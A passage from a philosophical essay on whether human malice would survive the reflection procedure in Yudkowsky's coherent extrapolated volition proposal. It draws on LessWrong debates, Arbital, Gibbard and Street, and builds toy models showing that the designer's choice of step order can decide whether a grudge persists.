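If he keeps his belief about killing, his volition might still not include the murder. But the malice would remain, because he would still want Steve to be harmed. Yudkowsky's final test doesn't change this. Reducing this Fred's hatred might make him reject the wish to kill, but he would see that prediction much as a brave man sees the news that a drug would make him a coward.

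A defender of CEV could reply that Fred would stop admiring his grandfather if he understood how lonely those forty years were. Perhaps he would, but Yudkowsky stipulated that the original Fred's ideal survives further learning, and we can stipulate the same here. We can't learn from either version how many real people have such ideals.

Even if this Fred's volition included killing Steve, CEV would not normally act on it, because the AI acts only where many people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky argued that hatred tends to cancel out when we combine people's wishes. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This is plausible for mutual hatreds, but if nearly everyone in a village hates Steve, their wishes also reinforce each other. Yudkowsky said he would refuse to help with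 certain things however coherently people wanted them, and that a CEV could properly refuse as well.

### Which question comes first

Yudkowsky's procedure depends on several choices about order. The AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire included before it extrapolates his volition. If he excludes his hatred at the start, it can't influence the later steps. Otherwise, it can affect which arguments convince him and whose company he seeks.

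It is less clear which version of Fred answers. Suppose that today's Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, but that after reading long histories of unpunished wrongs he would come to admire people who never forgive. His answer then depends on when the AI asks him, because he would exclude the hatred before reading the histories and include it afterwards.

One commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post distinguished the person we want to be from the person a much smarter version of us would want to be, and took CEV to mean the latter. Another doubted that the two differed meaningfully, because our present ideal is too vague until a smarter mind works out what we mean by it. That may be true of vague ideals, but Fred's present ideal is clear enough, and learning replaces it.

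Yudkowsky's discussion of wisdom suggests that at least some learning should come first. We can ask what definition of wisdom we would choose if we knew more and thought faster, then ask what definition that wiser self would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity of defining wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints.

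The choice of social influences raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky wanted to include forces that make people nicer, and said a CEV might exclude others as not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But which influences seem worthless depends on which ones people have already had. Fred might dismiss either peacemakers or vengeful company, depending on which he had already spent several simulated years with. Citing niceness as a reason to include social forces is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's refusal to favour compassion directly, although realism is a separate reason to include them.

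Yudkowsky also granted that extrapolating the wish to be better can increase spread as well as reduce it. It might reduce spread for someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into a great many other decisions. If Fred admires his gentle aunt as much as his unforgiving grandfather, the chance that he would forgive Steve may be no better than even, and Yudkowsky would want the AI to leave such a question open.

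In one passage, Yudkowsky allows the AI to adjust the order of evaluation. He would accept a rule that tries one order, tries a second if people's wishes don't cohere, and gives up if that fails too. He wanted this search to be small and to look only for coherence. But if hatreds usually cancel out, the search would tend to favour whichever order removes more of them, even if nobody had told the AI that hatred is bad.

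### Whether to find agreement before extrapolating

Yudkowsky's basic plan is to extrapolate people and then act where the results agree. Armstrong's *CEV* (2014), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes the reverse. Armstrong observed that people's ideologies are a poor guide to their everyday behaviour. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian might all be polite to their neighbours, or all be rude. Ideology is a better guide to how they vote, and a better one still to what they would do with complete power over the universe, when each might create an ideal world that the others would find hellish.

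He argued that the self-ideal clause draws mainly on these grand visions, so extrapolating people further makes it harder for them to agree. He thought it would be better to construct humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards.

In a hypothetical village, everyone is civil to Steve in the shop. Half the villagers admire saints, and the other half admire people who never forgive. If we look for agreement first, we find civility and extrapolate from that. If we extrapolate first, half the village may come to forgive Steve completely while the other half become his lifelong enemies, and the two halves may then agree on nothing that concerns him.

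Finding agreement first has a drawback, because people may agree on something terrible. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, the first step might discard the abolitionists' objections before extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to capture moral growth partly because earlier societies accepted such things as normal.

One commenter on Armstrong's post said that social pressure makes people behave alike without necessarily giving them the same values, so the villagers' civility may hide their disagreement rather than resolve it. Another expected agreement to become easier after extrapolation, because people have tended to cooperate more over time.

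A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's own suggested that the extrapolation would rely little on grand visions. The AI would model how people choose in concrete situations when they correctly expect what will happen. It wouldn't just tell a fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and record him shouting back. Asked whether this had always been the plan, the writer said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time and was still unsure how to balance what people decide verbally against their urges.

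The balance between verbal principles and feelings could reverse the result for both versions of Fred. The original Fred has a verbal principle against killing from hatred and an urge to kill Steve, so giving more weight to urges might keep the hatred in his volition. The other Fred has a verbal ideal of never forgiving, but his anger naturally fades, so giving more weight to how he feels over time might remove the hatred.

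Yudkowsky later clarified, in a remark quoted on LessWrong, that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, which need not be coherent as a whole.

### Revenge on the Capulets, and later revisions

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes three directions in which to extrapolate a person: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. The wish to be a better person and growing up together no longer appear as separate items.

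Its example of malice comes from *Romeo and Juliet*. Someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but would give up the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations over time.

This is a good argument against *taking* revenge, but it may not remove the desire for it. A person can decide that feuds are bad for civilization and still wish that the Capulets would suffer. He might be delighted if they all caught a painful disease, since that wouldn't start a feud. The talk therefore works best on someone who cares more about civilization than about the Capulets, or who had persuaded himself that revenge would do some good. A long talk with a grieving relative might strengthen his wish for revenge. The example therefore shows that some conversation would end that wish, but not that every reasonable series of conversations would.

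Arbital's other example is closer to Fred's case. Someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodwill. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would discover his bitterness toward people who wear green shoes and change his mind, but only because he doesn't want bitterness to guide him. A man proud of his bitterness could read the same printout and keep campaigning.

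More self-control wouldn't settle the matter either, because the original Fred could use it to restrain his hatred, while the other Fred could use it to keep his anger from fading. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was the parts that belong to the person he wishes he were.

A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, uses the person's own standards to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. The page also considers a pill that makes someone want to kill people. Taking the pill wouldn't make killing right, because what is right for him depends on extrapolating his actual mind, not the mind he would have after taking it. This would prevent anyone from adding malice to Fred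 with a pill, but it wouldn't protect against malice he already has and approves of.

The later account contains something closer to a rule against malice. The AI could run a fallback version if the extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to it would reject the first result. The fallback would discard the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would disregard everyone else's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. It might not exclude the unforgiving Fred, because he could care about everybody except Steve.

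A note added in 2023 and signed with Yudkowsky's initials warns about people who genuinely want to harm others. It credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a problem in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, a method of combining wishes in which representatives of different views bargain with each other. In the original version of the model, if they fail to agree, a random participant becomes dictator.

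Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. Even if the others all want the same heaven, failing to agree gives them a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. That averages −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to let the 1 per cent use all the resources as they like in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone.

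Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. His calculation applies only if those people still want to hurt others after extrapolation.

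## Whether cruelty survives reflection

Nobody knows how many people would still want to hurt others after extrapolation. Malice might be robustly dropped, meaning that enough reflection would remove it from everyone. It might also be robust in some people, who would keep it on every path, and procedure-dependent in others, who would keep it on only some paths, as Daniel does in the three-step example. A population could contain both groups, and if either exists, reflection doesn't reliably remove malice from everyone.

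### Evidence that could settle it

Suppose researchers recruited a large number of people with old grudges and gave them all the same experiences. A random half would meet the offender's family first, and the other half would begin with the record of the offence. Years later, 30 per cent of those who met the family first still want the offender to suffer, compared with 50 per cent of those who began with the record. (These numbers are invented.)

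If the two halves are otherwise alike, the order matters for at least 20 per cent of people. It could matter for as many as 80 per cent, if no one would keep their hatred in both orders. The share who would keep it in both could be anything from zero to 30 per cent. Recruiting more people wouldn't narrow this range, because each person can go through the experiences in only one order. An AI that could accurately simulate the same person in both orders would not have this problem.

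The claim that reflection cures everyone also needs a stopping point fixed in advance. Otherwise its supporters can say that anyone who still hates hasn't reflected enough. The experiments on rumination ended within minutes, which is far too soon to test the claim, and the debate has relied mostly on philosophical argument, history and guesswork.

### Arguments that rational people would agree

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge in what they want. On his view, a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do in their actual circumstances if they were fully rational. Following Williams, he held that a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. He added that correct deliberation includes looking for general desires that would explain and justify one's more specific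 desires, and revising whatever doesn't fit.

This could give Daniel some reason to give up his hatred. A general concern for people's welfare would explain why he wants his friends, his cousin and strangers in the news to be spared pain, but not why he wants Victor to suffer. Giving up that wish would make his desires tidier. But he could also make them tidier by wanting everyone who cheats a partner to suffer, if he were willing to include his cousin.

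Smith supported convergence partly by appealing to what we mean when we talk about reasons. When two people disagree about what there is reason to do, they think they are answering the same question, which would make little sense if each answer were correct for the person who gave it. He also argued from history that moral argument often produces agreement, and that it helped settle disputes about slavery and workers' rights that had once seemed permanent. Where disputes persist, he suggested, one side may be deferring to an authority instead of reasoning.

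The point about meaning shows that people assume there is a common answer, but they could be wrong. Smith accepted that without convergence there would be no reasons of the kind he described. The history is better evidence, though wars and laws also helped to end slavery. People who argue within one society also influence each other in ways other than reasoning. In Freivogel's simulations, where people reflected alone, most pairs who started from different judgements still ended up incompatible. Convergence also wouldn't guarantee kindness, since fully rational people might all agree that traitors should suffer.

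Christine Korsgaard tried to derive morality from rationality more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument. People who choose a goal treat it as worth pursuing, and so give it value. Korsgaard thinks that in doing so they also value themselves as rational choosers, and that they can't consistently deny the value of this capacity in others. On her view, a Mafioso can't justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone, so he fails as a rational agent.

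Critics reply that the condition of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. A toothache makes a dentist valuable to a patient, but the patient doesn't value the toothache. Even if Korsgaard is right that the Mafioso has made a mistake, an extrapolation removes his cruelty only if it corrects the mistake and the correction changes what he wants. Daniel might accept every step of her argument and still be pleased to hear that Victor was ill.

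### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

*Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, supplied the standard counterexample. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula wants other people to suffer, but he believes nothing false and makes no error of logic, so neither learning more nor becoming more consistent would correct him.

Sharon Street discusses the case in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes, so she accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. The rest of us could still have excellent reasons to stop him. Her title refers to Derek Parfit's imaginary character who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Most people find this character irrational. Street thinks he seems much less so once we imagine him in detail, perhaps as someone who feels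 detached from pain on Tuesdays, like a monk walking on hot coals.

A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that these details change the example. If the man feels detached on Tuesdays, he hardly suffers then, so his preference makes ordinary sense. In the post's test, the man will falsely believe on a Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so he won't feel detached. He must choose between intense suffering on that Tuesday and moderate suffering on the Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as ever.

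We can test Caligula in a similar way by offering him either real victims or actors who scream just as convincingly. Whichever he chooses, he will forget having chosen, believe that the victims were real and enjoy himself equally. If he doesn't mind which he gets, he wants the experience of watching people suffer, and an AI could satisfy him without hurting anyone. If he insists on real victims, he wants the suffering for its own sake. Gibbard's example requires this second kind of Caligula. I see no contradiction in him, although Korsgaard's argument, if it worked, would show that there is one.

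So the case gives good reason to think that facts and logic alone don't guarantee the removal of malice. But it isn't evidence about how common such people are, just as being able to describe a coherent person who only wants to count blades of grass isn't evidence about what real people want. The case also doesn't show how anyone would become like Caligula. He is already at an endpoint, with no opposing desires that reflection could strengthen, whereas Daniel has friends, doubts and occasional moments of pity.

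### A ruler with nothing left to fear

In 2026, contributors to LessWrong debated how often real people's malice would survive reflection. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, started the debate with *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), a post he described as written quickly. He used Putin as an example of a ruler whom many people consider evil, but intended the argument to cover ruthless people in general. One commenter pointed out that "coherent" in CEV refers mainly to combining many people's wishes, so the debate was, strictly, about one person's extrapolated volition.

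Habryka imagines that the ruler has everything he wants and no longer has to defend his position. The ruler can learn any fact, see the result of any experiment and make himself smarter and wiser if he chooses. Habryka denies that ruthlessness would make someone's extrapolated values worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot left to itself. He doesn't claim that all minds would converge under these conditions, and he allows that humans might diverge radically.

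Habryka argues that much of the cruelty we see in rulers is a means of keeping power. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whether or not he likes doing it. Once nobody can overthrow him, he no longer needs to be cruel. Habryka also thinks that rising to the top selects mainly for competence, and that people everywhere exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are.

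Several commenters doubted that rulers could give up their cruelty so easily. One suggested that people who practise ruthlessness for long enough come to value and defend it, which is Harsanyi's transmutation of a means into an end. Another argued that the ability to suppress rivals consists partly of traits such as paranoia, which a person can't simply set aside. Habryka answered that people get bored, imagine how things might have been and try not to be governed by accidents of their history, all of which should weaken such habits. That may be true, but it assumes that the person wants to lose those habits.

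Habryka's second argument is that hatred usually has limited targets. A ruler who hates Bob might keep Bob on Earth and torture him forever while the rest of the universe fills with flourishing people. To do worse, the ruler would have to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture, which Habryka thinks would require a strange combination of beliefs. Habryka also doesn't expect a ruler who creates admirers, or enemies to conquer, to cause much suffering. He expects the most efficient admirer to lack the capacity to suffer, just as the most efficient source of beef would be a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind.

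One commenter complained that Habryka applied this reasoning only to cruelty. If a ruler who wants submission would settle for something that merely looks submissive, a ruler who wants happy subjects might settle for something that merely looks happy.

The example of Bob also shows that Habryka is asking a different question from the one about Daniel. Habryka would call the future in that example good overall because so many people flourish in it. But even after unlimited reflection, the ruler still wants Bob to suffer, so an accurate model of the ruler's values would include malice. Even if Habryka is right about every ruler in history, reflection might leave most of their personal hatreds intact.

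### Enjoying power and wishing for hell

Habryka accepted that some people want others to suffer in general, and that his argument about limited targets doesn't cover them. He thought such people were extremely rare, even among the leaders of authoritarian states, and said that most reports of them turn out to come from propaganda.

Thane Ruthenis, another contributor, thought that plenty of people enjoy terrorizing others, and that admiration wouldn't give them the same pleasure. Such people might want a world with a group that everyone was allowed to mistreat. A later commenter cited prosecutions of people who blackmail children into harming themselves, and who tell each other how much they enjoy it. Habryka doubted that sadism was the main motive for these crimes. If the commenter is right, the cases show that sadism exists, but not whether it would survive long reflection.

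Another commenter suggested that a sadist wants a pleasant feeling, and would stop hurting people if it began to feel awful. Someone replied that we could describe almost any preference this way. The first commenter then distinguished wants that a person would lose if satisfying them stopped feeling good, such as watching films, from wants that would remain, such as looking after one's children. The commenter guessed that wanting to dominate people is the first kind. The choice between victims and actors would separate the two kinds, since someone who is happy with actors has a dangerous taste but not a malicious want.

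Ruthenis argued that someone who wants sinners to burn because God requires it may keep the wish after losing the faith. A person who grows up with a picture of a just world in which the wicked are in torment may still find that picture just after ceasing to believe in God. Another commenter thought that the believer might not even need to give anything up, because a person with unlimited power could decide that he was now the god who sends people to hell.

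Habryka thought that hardly anyone with an intact mind would prefer to keep false beliefs about important matters, and suggested a survey to find out. The survey would be useful, but it wouldn't answer Ruthenis, because Ruthenis's unbeliever has no false belief left to give up.

Brian Tomasik had made a similar point in *CEV*, a utilitarian critique that shares its short title with Armstrong's post. He expected some people to stop wanting eternal torture for others once they understood what it involved, and others to keep wanting it. For comparison, he noted that people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree, including some who are not religious. Someone replied that slightly more intelligence and wisdom would remove the wish to torture sinful children. The abortion comparison shows that moral disagreement can survive careful thought, but it is weaker evidence about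 wishes to cause pain, because both sides of that dispute can appeal to somebody's welfare.

The reply *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (6 May 2026) guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would be "CEV-monsters". Other participants gave much lower figures, but they weren't all counting the same thing.

| Who guessed | What the guess counts | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* | People who would hurt others for non-strategic reasons even when completely secure | 5–50% |
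| A commenter on that post | People with more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure | about 1% |
| A second commenter | People who would want large-scale suffering after reflection | under 5% |
| Habryka | The chance that the ruler in his example actively wants to torture people | about 3% |

None of these guesses is based on data. The second commenter could just about believe the range of 5 to 50 per cent if it included people who take revenge on particular enemies but are otherwise kind. Daniel would be in that group. Someone else objected to calling people monsters for valuing justice that involves some suffering. The author replied that proportionate punishment seemed fair and that punishing a person's descendants did not, with a grey area in between. The number of monsters therefore depends partly on where we draw the line between malice and deserved punishment.

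### Hatred that protects itself

One commenter told Habryka that his idea of hatred was too intellectual. In the commenter's account, someone obsessed with hurting Bob is infuriated by every thought of him and feels an urge to hurt him more, however much he already suffers. Once Bob is suffering as much as he can, the only way to go further is to make another Bob. Each act brings slight relief but doesn't resolve the original upset, so the person keeps escalating and never has a reason to stop.

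Habryka replied that this sounded like a "dysfunctional loop" that people wouldn't endorse. He had described hatred in intellectual terms because he was asking what would survive intellectual reflection. He thought that if hatred is mostly instinctive, that is evidence it won't survive. It should change a great deal once the person has plenty of everything, has thought for longer and is no longer in the loop. He also said he wasn't imagining an evil genie that grants every wish literally.

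The commenter agreed that this could happen. Some people would recognize the pattern as harmful and be glad to lose it, and something like therapy could help them. But others might feel that the hatred is part of who they are, or feel it too intensely to question it. Such a person would correctly see that letting go of the urge would mean less pain for Bob. Because he badly wants Bob to be in pain, he would take this as a reason *not* to let go, and would arrange his reflection so that it left his hatred intact.

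Daniel can refuse to become more forgiving without holding a false belief or making a logical error. If he wants Victor to suffer, and a more forgiving Daniel would do less to bring that about, then becoming more forgiving is a bad plan by his present standards. A mother would reason the same way about a pill that made her stop caring about her child. She would refuse it even if she knew she would feel perfectly content afterwards, because she cares about what happens to the child and not just about her own contentment.

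An extrapolation procedure may make the problem worse. In ordinary life, Daniel has little power over Victor, so letting his grudge fade doesn't affect Victor much. But if an AI is going to act on whatever Daniel wants at the endpoint, giving up the hatred could spare Victor a great deal of pain. A Daniel who "knew more" would presumably know this too, which would give him a reason to control his reflection.

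### Why the early steps decide

A toy model shows how much can depend on timing. Daniel's hostility, h, starts at 0.5. Some quiet, prosperous years would lower it by 0.3. A course in self-knowledge would leave h unchanged but let him predict how any experience would affect him. When h is at least 0.4, he refuses any experience he predicts will lower it. Below 0.4, he doesn't care enough about keeping his hostility to refuse anything.

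If the quiet years come first, h has fallen to 0.2 by the time Daniel takes the course. He doesn't mind losing the rest, and a few more quiet years bring h to zero. If the course comes first, he sees what the quiet years would do to him and turns them down. He also turns down Victor's family and everyone else who might soften him, so h never falls below 0.5.

In the three-step example, meeting the family had no effect on the version of Daniel who was already too hostile to listen. In this model, the meeting would soften him, so he refuses to go. Later experiences can't bring the two versions of him together, because he refuses any that he expects to soften him. Making him more intelligent only helps him predict which ones would. He has also reached an endpoint in the full sense, since further steps change nothing, but only because he refuses the ones that would change him.

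This is a good reason not to treat stability as a sign that reflection has gone well. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a related worry about views that define the right answer as wherever a person's reflection ends up. On such views, reflection could go in any direction and make that direction right simply by continuing in it, and someone who protects his hatred can make sure that it continues.

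Habryka's remark about loops is strongest when Daniel has mixed feelings about his own hatred. Many people would like to stop hating somebody, as Fred did in Yudkowsky's story about Steve, and they would welcome the quiet years. But whether Daniel endorses the loop may depend on when we ask him. Habryka expects people to reject the loop once they are out of it, by which time they have calmed down. If they could protect their hatred from change before calming down, they might never come to see it as a loop.

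*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* uses Hitler to make the same point. If he first gained perfect knowledge of economics and society, he might learn that Jews hadn't caused the problems he blamed on them, and give up his antisemitism. If he first gained the power to modify himself, he might worry about his values drifting and make his Nazi ideals permanent before learning anything. According to the post, it would be better for knowledge to come first, but a biased mind might misuse even perfect knowledge. Removing the bias beforehand would already be a kind of self-modification.

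One commenter on the post objected that nobody gains by turning a means into a permanent end. If Hitler hated Jews because he believed in a conspiracy, then by his own standards he should want to stop hating them if the conspiracy turned out to be imaginary. This is correct, but he would have to know which of his wants depend on which beliefs. Daniel may not know whether he still hates Victor because of the customers, and if he makes the hatred permanent today, he won't need to find out.

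Permanently fixing one's values is probably a mistake for someone who mainly wants to discover what is worth wanting, but it would be quite sensible for someone whose strongest wish is that Bob suffer. Others thought it was such an obvious mistake that a superintelligent adviser would talk people out of it, but an adviser who served the second person's wish faithfully might help them do it.

One commenter denied that learning and self-modification could come in different orders, because realizing something already changes a person. On this view, a Hitler who makes sure he never learns what he loses by hating hasn't finished extrapolating. That removes the problem by definition. We could say the same of any Daniel who still hates Victor, but then we could not find out whether reflection cures hatred, because we would count a process as reflection only if it ended the hatred.

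Two commenters described safeguards they would want for themselves. One would let a future self change almost anything if it first persuaded the present self to agree. The other would try each change in isolation, return to the earlier state, and let the earlier self read the record and decide whether to keep the change. The second commenter thought the first scheme probably wouldn't stop anyone from becoming a better person. I think both schemes might well stop Daniel. Under the second, he would try forgiveness for a month, return to his old state, read the record, and be disgusted by how warmly he had come to feel about Victor.

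These safeguards are less reliable against gradual change. One contributor pointed out that a short trial reveals a sudden disaster but may miss a drift over thousands of steps that each seemed reasonable. Such a drift could make a kind person cruel. It could also wear away Daniel's hatred, if each quiet week reduced it too little for him to bother refusing. So whether his hatred survives may depend on the size of the steps as well as their order.

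### Forecasts about a procedure

Habryka's forecast extrapolates the ruler under particular assumptions. He is safe and rich, has an AI that helps him avoid stupid mistakes, becomes more intelligent and has centuries or millennia to think. Zach Stein-Perlman questioned the last part, since people don't like to change their minds and may ignore an AI that tells them they have behaved badly. Habryka answered that an ambitious ruler would understand the value of intelligence and would have to work to stay the same for so long. A further reply was that the ruler could become far more intelligent without ever reconsidering his values.

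Habryka agreed that most of the ways such a ruler might actually gain control of the future would be "much dumber" than the one he had described. He also wasn't predicting that the ruler would become compassionate merely by becoming smarter. His critics often assumed that the ruler would control his own reflection or not reflect at all. So the two sides disagreed partly about what would happen to the ruler, and they could agree about his character and still make opposite forecasts about whether he would turn out well.

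The participants offered only a little historical evidence, all of it about how security affects rulers. One contributor thought that about half of the hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure had ruled fairly well, and that the nobles around the others had drawn them into serving their friends. Someone else wondered whether stories about good kings with bad advisers just flatter kings. The commenter who described the obsession with Bob thought that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea had become more brutal once nobody could restrain them. All of these rulers had courtiers and rivals, and none had long, well-advised reflection, so their histories are weak evidence about Habryka's procedure. They give some reason, though, to doubt that power and comfort are enough to end cruelty.

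The people around someone may matter as much as material comfort. Habryka observed that many fanatics give up or soften their views when the people around them change, and he took this as evidence that few are beyond reform. Another contributor replied that their views can last if their group stays together. Both points are consistent with a hatred whose survival depends on the extrapolation procedure. A procedure that moved a fanatic to a new town might end his hatred, while one that gave him unlimited wealth might preserve it by letting him bring his whole congregation with him.

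One participant was optimistic about kindness but thought the result would depend heavily on which kinds of wisdom a procedure increased, how far and in what order. In this participant's view, a lot of hatred comes from feeling unsafe, or from feeling worth less whenever the other person does well. A procedure that dealt with those feelings first might make even a terrible ruler kind. A critic of Habryka's post complained that, without an exact definition of the procedure, the post's conclusion depended mostly on the missing mathematics and little on psychology. That goes a little too far, since no procedure could make forecasts about Daniel without facts about him. But the example of the self-protecting hater shows that the same psychological facts can support either forecast.

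Another commenter replied that CEV wouldn't have to choose an order. It would consider all the possible branches of a person's reflection and look for agreement among them, treating disagreement as spread. That would keep the AI from taking the result of one chance branch as what the person wants. The AI would still need a way to weight the branches before it could decide whether Bob's torment belonged in its model of what the ruler wants.

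## Who decides: the person or the designer of the procedure

Somebody has to set the weights for those branches. For someone like Daniel, they could determine whether his hatred of Victor stays in the AI's model of what he values. We can state the worry as an argument:

1. For some people, a malicious want is procedure-dependent, so some admissible procedures keep it and others remove it.
2. An AI that acts on a person's extrapolated values must use some procedure.
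3. The person's present attitudes do not select one of the admissible procedures.
4. Whoever selects the procedure settles whether the want survives.

So in those cases the designer, not the person, decides whether the malice stays in the AI's model. The designer is whoever picks the procedure, which could be a programmer, a company or a public body.

Nobody has tested premise 1 on people with real grudges, but the experiments and simulations make it plausible, and the argument works even if the premise is true of only some of them. Premise 2 is hard to avoid. An AI that takes Daniel as he is today uses a procedure with no steps, which keeps his hatred. An AI that runs a hundred procedures and counts the results is using one large procedure that includes the rule for counting. An AI could also mark the hatred as unsettled and leave it alone, but somebody still has to decide how much the results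 must differ before a want counts as unsettled.

### Three people and four procedures

The constructed example from earlier shows how widely the conclusion applies. Meeting Victor's family (E) halves a person's hostility, h, if h is below 0.6, and reading the record (B) adds 0.3. The person endorses the hatred at the final review if h is at least 0.6.

Suppose four sequences of these steps are admissible. Daniel starts at 0.5, his mildly annoyed brother at 0.2, and Nadia, whose savings Victor lost, at 0.7. The table gives h just before the review, and the result.

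| Steps before the review | Brother | Daniel | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, B | 0.4, dropped | 0.55, dropped | 1.0, endorsed |
| B, E | 0.25, dropped | 0.8, endorsed | 1.0, endorsed |
| E, B, E | 0.2, dropped | 0.275, dropped | 1.0, endorsed |
| B, E, E | 0.125, dropped | 0.8, endorsed | 1.0, endorsed |

The brother drops his ill will and Nadia keeps hers whichever procedure the designer picks. Only Daniel's result depends on that choice. His psychology limits the possible results, and the procedure determines which one he gets. If one person in ten is like Daniel, the designer's choice affects the result for a tenth of people.

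When we compare Daniel with other people, it is fair to say that he still decides, because his own hostility makes him respond as he does. If Daniel and Nadia both go through E and then B, only their psychology can explain why she endorses her hatred and he doesn't. But Daniel brings the same psychology to all four procedures, so it can't explain why he forgives Victor under two of them and not under the others.

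The designer may also have influence that the table doesn't show, because somebody wrote the standards that made these four procedures admissible. Suppose the standards required people to hear the other side before reading any record of an offence. Only the procedures "E, B" and "E, B, E" would remain, and Daniel's hatred would count as robustly dropped. If the standards instead required people to establish the facts before meeting anyone, his hatred would count as robust. Both requirements sound reasonable, and under either one the designer could truthfully say that every admissible procedure gave the same answer.

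### Whether Daniel's own preferences pick the procedure

The most promising reply to premise 3 is that Daniel has preferences about how his own mind should change, and the designer only has to follow them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give this reply some support in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They observe that many fields define a person's interests as what they would prefer with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. They argue that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. If Daniel thinks he sees Victor most clearly when he is angry, a designer who has him reflect calmly has already overruled him on how to reflect.

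Franklin and colleagues also discuss preferences about how preferences form. Daniel might be willing to forgive Victor but not want anyone to trick him into it. The researchers cite a philosophical argument that subliminal influence violates a person's autonomy because the person can't understand why they have the resulting preference. On that basis, Daniel could reject hidden messages and accept a visit to the family.

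Preferences like these mostly rule out procedures, and the admissible procedures are already the ones that Daniel's attitudes don't rule out. To defeat premise 3, his attitudes would have to favour some of the four remaining procedures over the others. They would if he asked to meet the family before reading the file and didn't waver. A designer who followed that instruction wouldn't be deciding for him.

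The philosopher who imagined himself with a galaxy-sized brain doubts that people's attitudes are usually this helpful. Few people have an explicit plan for working out their values, and if an AI tried to infer one from what they would do in various situations, the answer might depend on the weather or what they ate for breakfast. Other people have conflicting views about procedures. Daniel might believe both that a fair man hears the other side first and that a fair man checks the facts first. Telling him to resolve this by the best kind of reflection is like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to vote on the matter using the best method.

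Even a clear meta-preference may not settle the matter. Suppose a man wants a colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Theories of idealization tend to side with the wish to be rid of it, but the philosopher points out that both are just desires, and asks why one should take priority because it is about the other. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. That seems right, but if Daniel hates Victor intensely and mildly wishes he didn't, the designer still has to decide how the two compare.

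Daniel could also be wrong about which procedure he wants. He might choose to read the record first, then reconsider that choice when he learns that he would lose every friend who still speaks to Victor because of the resulting hatred. If the AI treats his present choice of procedure as final, he can't correct a mistake like that.

### Whether the regress can end

If we let a better-informed Daniel choose the procedure, the AI needs another procedure to find out what he would choose, and somebody has to select that one too. We could end this regress by asking, as Yudkowsky did with definitions of wisdom, which of the four procedures Daniel would choose after going through each of them, and repeating the question with his choice until his answer stops changing.

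Suppose Daniel trusts whatever brought him to his current view. After either procedure that begins with the family, he chooses E, B, E, because he thinks the visits helped him see clearly. After either one that begins with the record, he chooses B, E, because he thinks the record kept him from being sentimental. His answer soon stops changing, but which of two final answers he reaches depends on where he began, and in one of them he still hates Victor.

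Daniel's sense of fairness might instead survive his hatred. Even after reading the record first, he would think he should have listened to the family before making up his mind. He would then choose E, B, E from every starting point, so the regress would end in agreement and the designer's initial choice would make no difference. His choices need not even agree on a single procedure, because he would forgive Victor after either E, B or E, B, E.

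So the regress might end in agreement for some people and not for others, and nobody knows the proportions. People who protect their hatred from change would presumably resemble the first Daniel. His case also shows how easily a procedure can make a person who goes through it approve of it. For example, someone who brainwashed Daniel into wanting only paperclips could also make him grateful for it.

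Adding more checks doesn't remove the need to choose a procedure. Suppose ten copies of Daniel think for a thousand years, and another ten review every step. We could always ask for a hundred copies or a million years instead, and that might give a different answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

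The philosopher concludes that none of these hypothetical selves has the final word. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, the philosopher thought the friend could simply reject that self. If somebody gave Daniel the chance, he could likewise look at his forgiving and unforgiving selves and choose between them, which would make the decision his own. But he would be making up his mind at that moment, so the AI could not claim to have discovered what he valued all along.

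### Designers who foresee the result

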